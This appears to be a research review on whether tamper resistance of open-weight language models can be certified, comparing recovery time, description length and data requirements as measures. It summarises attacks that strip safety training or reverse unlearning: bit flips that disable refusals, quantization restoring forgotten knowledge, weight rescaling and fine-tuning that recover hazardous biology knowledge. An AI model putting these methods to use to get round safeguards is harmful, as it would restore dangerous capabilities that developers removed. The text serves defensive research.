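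The experimenters repeated this arrangement with a trainable output layer on top of a frozen language model with 160 million weights. At every scale the untrained layer's output carried no information about the task, yet recovery was faster at larger scales. They also trained a very small version of the language model BERT on a classification task and then unlearned it, which lowered accuracy from 91.7% to about 53%. Recovery took 252 steps on average over three runs, compared with 75 for a model that had never trained on the task, so unlearning looked more protective than never having learned. In one of the three runs, the experimenters rescaled the attention weights without changing any output, and recovery fell from 280 steps to 25. One run is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it shows that models with the same outputs can have very different recovery times. The paper reports a similar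 effect in the data-filtered *Deep Ignorance* models.

Curvature does change under rescaling, so a certificate based on it avoids this limit. It could correctly assign a long recovery time to the slow version and a short one to the fast version. That helps only if the attacker has to train the version the developer released. If the attack family includes the rescaling, the relevant recovery time is again that of the fastest version the attacker can reach.

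### Limits on progress

To limit an attacker, a bound has to cap how much each step can achieve. Suppose the gradient is no longer than $G$ anywhere along the path and the learning rate is at most $\eta$. A step of gradient descent then moves the weights by at most $\eta G$ and lowers the loss by at most $\eta G^2$, so reducing the loss by $\Delta$ takes at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{\eta\,G^2}$$

steps. In the one-weight model with $s=0.01$, cutting the error to a tenth lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.005. The gradient is never longer than 0.01, so with a learning rate of 1 the attacker needs at least 4,950 steps. That is well below the true figure of 23,025, but it is a real lower bound. After rescaling, $G$ is 1 and the bound falls to a single step.

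A developer can't enforce either condition, because the attacker sets the learning rate and can increase the gradient by rescaling. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that any guarantee of tamper resistance must constrain the dynamics of the attack, bounding the attacker's possible progress along every permitted path. This requires limiting the step size and controlling how the gradients change while the model learns. A statistic measured once, at release, does neither. The paper derives a recovery time from the gradients' strength and direction, but labels it an upper bound on attack time, not a certificate.

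SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, which is a separate problem. Rosati and colleagues think it is mainly useful where there is no determined adversary and the risk is accidental tampering. In those settings, SpecDef would prevent accidents by stopping users from adapting the model, and most people who want open weights want to adapt them.

The natural remedy is to raise curvature only for harmful data. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* attempted this by adding two terms to pretraining, one that worsens the condition number for the harmful task and one that improves it for the original task. For linear models, whether this can work depends on the angle between the main directions in which the two datasets vary. If both vary mostly along the same directions, it is hard to slow training on one without slowing training on the other. This matters for biology, where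 much of a harmful dataset's content also appears in textbooks.

In July 2026, Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues pursued the same aim in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. As its title indicates, the paper extends SpecDef by controlling curvature for a chosen distribution of data and giving guarantees that hold for a finite sample from that distribution. According to the October paper, its convergence guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. A developer could then hope to leave ordinary fine-tuning unaffected, but an attacker who rescales the weights or trains on different data may fall outside those assumptions.

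*Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer meant to block harmful examples from producing gradients, so the model can't learn from them. After further training on harmless data, the layer still separated most safe examples from harmful ones in three test sets. According to the paper, the safeguard can last if it blocks all the harmful data, but it fails if some examples get through and contribute gradients. An attacker who has downloaded the model can test examples on it to look for ones that get through.

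A defender could accept these limits and guarantee resistance only to named optimizers and learning rates. Such a guarantee would be honest, and useful against people who run unmodified standard software. But a proof about AdamW doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly or merges them with another model, and each added optimizer needs a new proof. The defenses also shift much of the attacker's difficulty from computation to knowing what to change, since rescaling a model or adding layers takes little computation compared with pretraining.

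## The case for description length

An attacker facing SpecDef needs little computation but must find out which layers the developer changed and how to change them back. Description length measures this kind of difficulty. It is the number of bits in the shortest program that, given the released weights, performs a harmful task to a chosen standard. The program may fine-tune the model, edit its weights or just prompt it. Because the definition covers every program, a proof that the shortest one is long would also apply to attacks that nobody has invented.

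### From strings to tasks

The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a few dozen characters. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, because fewer than $2^k$ programs are shorter than $k$ bits, and each prints only one string. In theory the choice of programming language matters little, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator of fixed length.

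Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, extend this from strings to tasks. They want to make precise the claim that language models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out. In their framework, a task $T$ consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

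$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

A second version lets the program read a model's weights $\theta$, which don't count toward its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

A program that solves 90% of grade-school math problems without a model would presumably be very long, since it has to parse English and work out the calculation. A program that can call a good language model might need only a few lines, in which case $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is large.

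The weights can't make a task more complex, because a program can ignore them, so $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is never above $C(T_\delta)$. A safeguard therefore can't make the task harder than it would be without the released weights, and $C(T_\delta)$ expresses that limit in bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ to measure the safety of open-weight releases. If it is low for some unsafe task, they write, "releasing the model weights does not make" that task easier to solve. This measures the danger a release adds, whereas resistance to tampering corresponds more closely to $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, which a safeguard should raise. A release can add little danger and still resist tampering poorly, since a task that is simple for everybody has a low $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ and a low $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$.

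The difference is also harder to estimate. $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model, and nobody knows how to look for that program. Experiments could at best put upper limits on both terms, and subtracting one upper limit from another gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore measure only $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$.

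### Turning data, adapters and prompts into programs

Any program that works gives an upper bound on $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write theirs in Python and build them in three ways.

In the data method, the program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The program stores the examples in compressed form, using the model's own predictions, to keep its length down. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token of probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token of probability 1/1000 takes about ten. The program decompresses a batch with the current model, trains the model on that batch, and then uses the updated model to decompress the next one.

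In the adapter method, the program contains the trained weights of a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's own weights. Each adapter weight normally takes 16 bits. In the prompt method, the program contains a compressed prompt, usually with a few worked examples, and does not change the model's weights.

The length of a program is the size of its script plus whatever data, weights or text it contains. The work of producing the program doesn't count toward its length. If somebody trains an adapter on 395,000 examples, the program needs to contain only the adapter.

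They tested three models on grade-school math (the GSM8K benchmark), English-to-French translation and instruction following. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. At least 2,080 of those bits were ordinary Python. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. For translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts tended to work best among the shortest programs, data in the middle range and adapters among the longest.

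Post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and solve problems, made these programs much shorter. After pretraining alone, Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, bits beyond the first ten thousand or so barely changed the score. Part of this drop may have occurred because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

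A developer adding a safeguard wants to lengthen the programs for harmful tasks. Post-training could work against this by also shortening the programs for harmful tasks that use the same skills as harmless ones, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

### Harmful tasks on defended models

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ for a harmful task on a defended model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only harmless tasks, on models without added defenses. But some attacks on safety-trained or unlearned models are simple enough to give a rough upper bound on $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$.

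In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) broke the refusals of safety-trained models by changing 5 to 25 stored bits. Specifying the position of one stored bit in a model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes about 37 bits, so a list of 25 positions would take about 925. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that an edit involving no training lowered the refusal rate of an open model with 320 billion weights by 41 to 89 percentage points. Refusal training seems to add very little description length, which fits the view that it leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

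Some unlearning methods have failed against even shorter programs. In one case from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), a model retained 13% of the knowledge it was supposed to lose, but rounding its weights to lower precision raised that to about 89%. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that rounding requires no special prompts, no access to the training process and no further optimization. With standard libraries, the program could be a few lines long.

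Newer methods do better against this attack. The one in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* kept word-for-word recall low after rounding to four bits, and *KUDA* (2026) reports that its models' scores on hazardous knowledge in WMDP stayed about the same. These results rule out one short program, but others remain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) fully restored forgotten WMDP knowledge in a different set of unlearned models by fine-tuning on a few relevant examples, while irrelevant examples did not restore it. These relevant examples also make a fairly short program, although the paper doesn't give their size in bits.

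### The counting bound

A simple argument connects these program lengths to tampering. Suppose an attacker runs a deterministic algorithm on the released weights. Its code takes $p$ bits and its data compress to $d$ bits, for a total of $k$. The result is a model $m$ that scores at least $\phi$ on the harmful task. We can now write a program that contains the code and the compressed data, unpacks the data, runs the attack and passes each question to $m$. This program performs the task, so it is at least as long as the shortest program that does:

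$$C(T_\phi\mid\theta)\;\le\;p+d+c\;=\;k+c$$

The constant $c$ covers the instructions for unpacking the data and running the resulting model, and it is the same for every attack.

Defenders can use the contrapositive. If $C(T_\phi\mid\theta)$ is greater than $k+c$, every attack that uses $k$ bits or fewer will fail, however much computation it uses and whether the attacker fine-tunes, merges models or invents a new method. Models in the harmful set must also have general ability, but adding a requirement can't make the shortest program shorter, so the bound still holds.

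The bound also limits how many models an attacker can reach. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, so an attacker with $k$ bits can reach fewer than $2^{k+1}$ models. For $k=1{,}000$, this is a tiny fraction of the possible settings of eight billion weights. The small fraction is no evidence of safety, because the attacker needs only one harmful model, and short programs are far more likely than randomly chosen weights to produce something useful.

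Counting proves resistance when the attacker needs facts that the model could not have learned. Suppose the task is to recite a list of 36 random eight-digit identifiers, which together contain about 950 bits. The developer trained the model before anyone drew the list, so the weights contain no information about it. Programs shorter than 930 bits can produce fewer than $2^{930}$ of the $2^{950}$ equally likely lists. The chance that any of them produces the right one is below $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. This lower bound on program length applies to every possible attack and needs no experiment.

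Unlike a random list, much of dangerous biology follows from general principles or overlaps with ordinary textbooks, and a model can fill many gaps by itself. The same argument therefore doesn't establish how many bits a real attacker would need.

For real tasks, a successful attack gives an upper bound on description length. The 395,000 math examples used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed to about 30 million bits. That is only 76 bits each, probably in part because many are variations on the same problems. Each of TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples, which would take only 1.35 million bits, or about 170 kilobytes, even at 1,000 bits per example. Identifying the best of 40 attack settings takes fewer than six bits if the list of settings is public, but it saves the attacker 39 runs. The length of a piece of information is therefore a poor guide to how much computing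 it saves.

Description length can also be small when weight-space distance is large. A developer can move a model any distance by adding noise from a pseudorandom generator, which produces its whole output from a short starting number called a seed. If the seed has 64 bits, a program can subtract the noise, apart from rounding errors, using those 64 bits and a short script. A program this short could undo even a distance of 404, like that of the noisy Qwen model. The program's length doesn't measure how hard it is to find the seed.

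### Randomness and feedback

Most attacks use random numbers, for instance to shuffle the training data. Recording the random choices that worked turns such an attack into a fixed program, and this takes few bits if the attack often succeeds. If each seed in a public list works with probability $q$, a working seed should turn up within roughly the first $1/q$ entries, and recording its position takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This adds two or three bits for an attack that works one time in five, and about 128 bits for one that has to guess a 128-bit key.

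An attacker may also learn from a scorer, which could be an automatic judge or a test in a laboratory. If the scorer answers only yes or no, a program can contain a record of its answers in place of the scorer, at one bit per attempt. With $r$ bits for randomness and $f$ for feedback, the bound becomes

$$C(T_\phi\mid\theta)\;\le\;p+d+r+f+c$$

If the attacker has the scorer as a program, the program's length can replace $f$. A judge that anyone can download then adds almost nothing to the description length.

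Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts information the same way for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives rewards for good answers. A run with about 10,000 math problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most about 320,000 bits. Supervised training supplies far more, because every token of an example answer can carry information.

The information a model needs to learn may be much shorter than the record of feedback used to train it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems, with four attempts at each in each of three passes, giving up to 90,000 yes-or-no rewards. Training changed only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, a total of 208 bits, and raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The 208 bits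 don't include the script, and part of the improvement may have come from learning how to present answers, since the untrained model already scored 88.2% under another setup. Even so, the result suggests that a model may need very little information to improve at a task it can nearly do.

Feedback helps much less when the model lacks the facts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, put random codes in the training data for a small model. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none. The model never produced a correct eight-digit code during training, so it was never rewarded for one. Even for two-digit codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of its 1,536 attempts at each code were right. Feedback on each attempt provides at most one bit of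 information, and an expected failure provides almost none.

On arithmetic, which the model could already do fairly well, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits of information about particular examples, compared with 193 for supervised training. This is consistent with the counting bound because the model generated the correct answers itself, and a program's length doesn't include the model it is given.

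These results suggest that a scorer could help an attacker a great deal against refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model. If the developer has removed the knowledge, the attacker has to get most of the missing bits from somewhere else. But the experiment used arbitrary codes in a model with half a billion weights, so it is only indirect evidence about biology.

### Why mutual information is a different measure

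Some proposals for tamper resistance speak of removing information from a model, and usually mean mutual information. For two random quantities $Y$ and $Z$, this is

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. Mutual information describes how two quantities vary together across a probability distribution. Description length concerns one particular set of weights and everything a program could do with them.

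*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* considers two versions of information content. For data filtering, it is how much the weights reveal about a randomly drawn harmful dataset. For unlearning, it is how much the model's internal representation reveals about the correct answer to a harmful question. The paper gives an example in which both are zero, yet the attacker needs only one step.

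This is the earlier two-weight model with $b$ fixed at 1. It computes $ax$, where $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the correct answer is $y=x$. The developer releases it with $a=0$, so its output is always zero and contains no information about $y$. The developer never trained on the harmful data, so the weights contain no information about it either. As before, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1 and the loss to zero. The model can also have a separate set of weights for useful work, which the attack does not change.

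Any guarantee based only on these two quantities has to cover this release, so at zero information the resistance it guarantees can be no more than one step. Description length handles this example correctly. "Set $a$ to 1" is a very short program, so $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is low, which matches the release's almost complete lack of resistance. The task is just as simple without the model, since a program can copy its input to its output. $I(T_\delta;\theta)$ is therefore also close to zero, as it should be, because the release gives an attacker nothing of value.

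Mutual information can also stay the same while recovery time changes. In another example from the paper, a model consists of one weight that starts at zero. Training uses one harmful example, whose label is randomly $-1$ or $+1$, and several safe examples labeled zero. Suppose there are ten examples in total and the learning rate is 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5 times its label. If it comes first, each of the nine safe examples then halves the weight, which leaves about 0.001 times the label. Either way, the sign of the weight reveals the label, so the weight carries exactly one bit of information about it. But fine-tuning on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 takes 12 steps to bring the loss below 0.01 if that example came last in training, and 19 if it came first.

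A program that reads the sign gets the label right in both cases. The advantage is trivial for a single label, but if a thousand weights each stored a random label this way, the labels would take 1,000 bits to write out, and a short program could read them all from the release. Description length would therefore reveal knowledge that later training had almost hidden. In two experiments with Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery also tended to be faster when the target data came later in training, but neither experiment measured the information in the models.

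The experiment on BERT-Tiny, the very small language model that unlearning slowed down, compares the information measured from the model's last layer with recovery. The information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | Accuracy on the target classes | Measured information | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 91.7% | 0.457 | 0 |
| Trained, then unlearned | 53.4% | 0.115 | 252 |
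| Pretrained, never trained on the task | about 50% | not measured | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 0.140 | more than 1,000 |

The random model had slightly more measured information than the unlearned one but took at least four times as long to recover. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, in the two earlier layers, the unlearned model had more information than the random one, 0.178 and 0.150 against about 0.140. The figures also measure how well a simple classifier could predict the answer from the representation, which is not strictly mutual information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that a language model's exact internal values preserve everything in its input. If that holds here, the true mutual information would be about the same for both models and could not be used to predict which recovers faster.

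The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models give a larger example. After 293 updates, the filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When the experimenters rescaled the filtered model's attention weights before training, without changing its outputs, it reached 69.3%. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. However, on questions the attack had not used, the rescaled model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so some of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models may be real.

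Rescaling a model's weights hardly affects description length. A program for the original weights will work on the rescaled ones if it first undoes the rescaling, and for a single scale factor those instructions add perhaps a few hundred bits. But rescaling can change how long a particular fine-tuning run takes, so description length can't predict that time.

### What nobody can compute

No program can calculate $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ for every task and model. The standard proof for strings is by contradiction. If a program could calculate the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program would be far shorter than a million bits, but no program that short can print a string that complex.

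Experiments can therefore give only upper bounds, as attack runs do, and a better encoding can lower them greatly. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares adapters for a small model that screens text for harmful content. One ordinary LoRA adapter took 1,974,975 bits, while a more compact design took 1,691. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters could store between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight, so counting 16 bits per weight probably greatly overstates how much they store. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried and failed to shorten their programs by combining the data and adapter methods. They could not tell whether the programs were already close to the shortest possible or the combination was a poor one.

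In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) looked for the smallest compressed adapter that keeps 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. With the same math data, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per adapter weight and Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03, so a developer can't assume that the length measured for one model applies to a related one. They also found another case in which distance misleads. Of two compressed adapters of about the same size, the one with weights closer to the original kept 3% of the improvement and the other kept 86%.

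A program could score about 60% on WMDP-bio without any knowledge of biology by storing the answers to 595 of the 1,273 questions and guessing the rest. At two bits each, the stored answers would take up 1,190 bits. The definition of $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ avoids this problem by averaging over a distribution of questions, but an experiment has to use a finite set, so program lengths of a few thousand bits are meaningful only if the questions are new.

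The definition also sets no limit on running time. If the attacker has a scorer, a short program can try every possible change to the weights until one passes, although it would never finish in practice. A time-bounded version of complexity excludes such programs.

The hardest question in practice is which bits to count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the code in Python libraries, and they acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by putting an entire program into a library. In theory, the choice of language or library changes every length by at most a constant, but if one library contains a biology textbook and another doesn't, that constant may be millions of bits, far more than the 4,358 that Olmo3-32B needed for math.

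A real attacker can use everything publicly available, including textbooks, datasets and other open models. Let $W$ denote all of this material. The relevant quantity is then $C(T_\delta\mid\theta,W)$, the length of the shortest program that can read both the release and all of $W$. If a missing fact is in a public paper, the program needs only enough bits to identify the paper. Once somebody publishes a tampered copy of the model, the program needs little more than its web address.

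## The case for counting the data an attacker needs

An attacker can download a page of a public textbook for free but may never get a page of unpublished laboratory notes, even though the two pages may have the same description length. For a rare, specialized harm, good training data may be harder to obtain than computers or software. On this view, a release is resistant if no learning algorithm can make it harmful with the data an attacker could realistically collect.

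O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* that needing good data could be a stronger obstacle to attackers than needing more fine-tuning steps. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the compute, code and expertise to run several thousand. Their attacks used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, which cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that a comparable dataset might take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. Data on truly dangerous subjects could be even harder to assemble. The estimate is loose because the $200,000 also paid for thousands of expert-written questions, and the documents include published biology papers. They acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to an attack's success.

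### The smallest dataset that could work

Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples from which some algorithm can reach a chosen standard. Let $D_n$ be $n$ examples drawn at random from a source the attacker can use, and let $\mathcal K$ be a set of learning algorithms. For released weights $\theta$ and harmful set $H$, define

$$N(\theta)=\min\Big\{n:\ \Pr\big[A(\theta,D_n)\in H\big]\ge 0.95\ \text{ for some }A\in\mathcal K\Big\}$$

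Like the attacker's budget, $\mathcal K$ has to exclude algorithms with a harmful model written into them. Learning theory usually does this by requiring a single algorithm to succeed on every task in a family. For example, if the task is to learn the birthdays of a thousand invented people, the algorithm has to work whatever the birthdays are, so nobody can write the answers into it.

When a task depends on knowing unrelated facts, one can prove a lower bound on the data an attacker needs. Suppose a test has four-option questions about such facts, and neither the release nor the algorithm contains any of them. An attacker who supplies a share $s$ of the facts can expect a score of $s+(1-s)/4$. An expected score of 60% requires $s$ to be at least 0.467, so the attacker has to find nearly half the facts, however good the algorithm is. If a few general rules answer most of the questions, the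 attacker may need far fewer examples.

The number of examples a successful recipe uses is only an upper bound on $N(\theta)$. TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks all used 1,350 examples, so they don't show whether 50 would have worked. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. The model's performance improved sharply on some tasks with the first 50 examples, but barely improved on others until the dataset was much larger. Its accuracy before training did not reliably indicate which tasks would need more data. A low score on a harmful test before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how much data the attacker needs.

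Je and Raffel could partly predict how much data a task needs from 32 labeled examples, by checking whether the examples the model was unsure about produced gradients in similar directions. The rank correlation with the measured result was 0.675. A developer could run such a check with little effort before a release. But the check predicts the data needed for only one training recipe, and rescaling the weights can change the directions of the gradients.

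### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Two models can score the same on a test even though one has the ability being tested and doesn't show it. Fine-tuning elicits an ability if the model already gained it in pretraining, and teaches it if the training data supplies what the model lacked. It may also do some of both. An attacker who only has to undo refusal training is mostly eliciting, and so should need little data.

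Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from its training examples. It relies on the same kind of coding that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to shorten their programs. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only the sender has the answers. Each answer costs fewer bits to send the better the current model predicts it, and both parties train their copies on it before moving to the next. The excess description length, or EDL, is the total cost minus what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

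$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new questions. The first term covers only the first pass through the data, even if training continues for several more passes.

Two invented models both begin by guessing among four options, so the first answer takes 2 bits to encode. One model has the ability in latent form, and its eight answers take 2 bits, 1 bit, and then 0.2 bits each for the remaining six, for a total of 4.2. The other lacks the ability, and its answers take 2, 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 bits, for a total of 10. Both models end at 0.2 bits per new answer, or a probability of about 87% on the correct option. Subtracting this final rate for all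 eight answers, $8\times0.2=1.6$ bits, gives an EDL of 2.6 bits for the first model and 8.4 for the second.

The table repeats the calculation for shorter runs, assuming that a model's average cost on new questions equals the cost of the next answer in its list.

| Examples | Latent ability: EDL | Per example | Missing ability: EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
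| 4 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 8.4 | 1.05 |

Donoway and colleagues expect this pattern. EDL per example falls as the dataset grows if training elicits an existing ability, because later examples add little, but it can rise if training teaches a new one, until the model has seen enough to generalize. The two models here have the same EDL with four examples, so a measurement at a single dataset size could fail to distinguish them.

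The framework also explains how one example can be enough. Suppose a model can already follow any of 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them fits the example. The model assigns the example's answer a probability of 1/1,024, so the example provides 10 bits of information, which is enough to select the right rule.

A companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested these ideas on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model a skill it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach comparable performance. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary, first teaching a model a related skill cut the information it needed for the main task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is better evidence than a comparison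 of different tasks, because the experimenters changed what the model already knew and kept the task the same.

Eliciting and teaching showed a similar difference in the number of trained weights they needed. When eliciting, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight, but when teaching, the threshold was above 1 bit per weight. The earlier paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands.

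As a measure of tamper resistance, EDL has the same main weakness as recovery time. Donoway and colleagues emphasize that it depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can give a different value. Rescaling the weights can also change EDL by changing how quickly the model's predictions improve. The EDL measured using one attack therefore isn't a lower bound on the information every attack needs.

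EDL also leaves out some of the data an attacker has to find. It counts the information in the answers but treats the questions as given, though they may be just as scarce. It also counts only what helps with new questions, so if someone teaches a model a thousand unrelated facts and tests it on a thousand others, the expected EDL is about zero, as it is for random labels. A low EDL can therefore mean either that the model already had the ability or that the attacker would have to supply every fact separately, which are opposite situations for a defender.

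### Asking for facts the attacker did not supply

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that can reveal whether unlearned facts are still in a model's weights. They made a model unlearn facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They then trained it on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the 628 don't reveal the 157, a large improvement on the 157 should come from knowledge that unlearning left in the weights.

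The experiments tested RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers as unlearning methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B. The model unlearned the facts as ordinary text, but the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. After the attack, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same training. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%, which keeps roughly four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing. There is still little doubt that most of the knowledge survived.

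Deeb and Roger explain that counting steps or examples can't show whether a model recalled old knowledge or learned it afresh. Nobody has a reliable baseline for how many examples each should take, so recovery after 100 examples could be either. Defenses that slow fine-tuning make the count even harder to interpret. Testing the model on facts that weren't in the attacker's training data avoids the problem, and lets the attacker train for longer without teaching the model the answers. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a different attack might recover them.

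To recover facts from these unlearned models, an attacker needed some related data, but not the specific facts they wanted. Training on that data restored knowledge it did not contain, as also happened with the forgotten airplanes in the image experiments. If the facts had been absent from the models, the attacker would have had to find each one.

Recovery was less complete for invented birthdays, which the experimenters had added by fine-tuning, than for facts learned in pretraining. Tests that use invented facts, such as the fictional authors in *Distance Is Not Enough*, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. Deeb and Roger also had to remove WMDP questions that tested skills or that depended on the same information as other questions. Biology facts are evidently not all independent, so an attacker could teach a model some of them and get others as a by-product. A lower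 bound that assumes the facts are independent is therefore too high for a biology test.

### Models that never read the material

If training data is what an attacker lacks, keeping the relevant texts out of pretraining should force the attacker to teach the model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove such texts. They used a language model to extract key terms from the WMDP documents, then flagged every pretraining document containing at least two of those terms. The strong filter removed all flagged documents. A weaker version sent some of them to a small classifier, which could restore those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

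Filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability in models with 6.9 billion weights. The main attack took 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, which came from two passes over the WMDP documents. Across two full and two parameter-efficient fine-tuning runs, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' score either, while a defense based on Circuit Breakers quickly failed. This supports the idea that earlier methods hide knowledge, whereas filtering keeps models from learning it.

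The 10,000 steps aren't a general measure of how long filtering lasts. The attack used a single learning rate, and O'Brien and colleagues say that other kinds of tampering could well do better. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a filtered model scored above 60% on WMDP-bio after 126 steps. The figure of 305 million tokens could also overstate how much data an attacker needs, because long scientific papers contain a lot of text that doesn't help answer a particular question, and an attacker might choose data closer to the test.

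The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one was trained only until it passed 50% on the biology test. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from what remains, and these experiments can't show how much more.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured resistance directly in tokens of training data. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed the most medical documents, which held 20% of the tokens, from a web corpus. Some models also received suppression during pretraining, an extra update every 50 steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the full corpus had before any attack. The table gives the tokens needed, in millions, with the learning rate and schedule that needed the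 fewest for each model.

| Weights in model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the tokens an attacker needed by a factor of about 20, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, with almost no increase in loss on general text. Loss increased more on biology, the most closely related subject the model was meant to retain. Both token counts are small in absolute terms. At the average document length in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, they equal about 16 and 335 documents.

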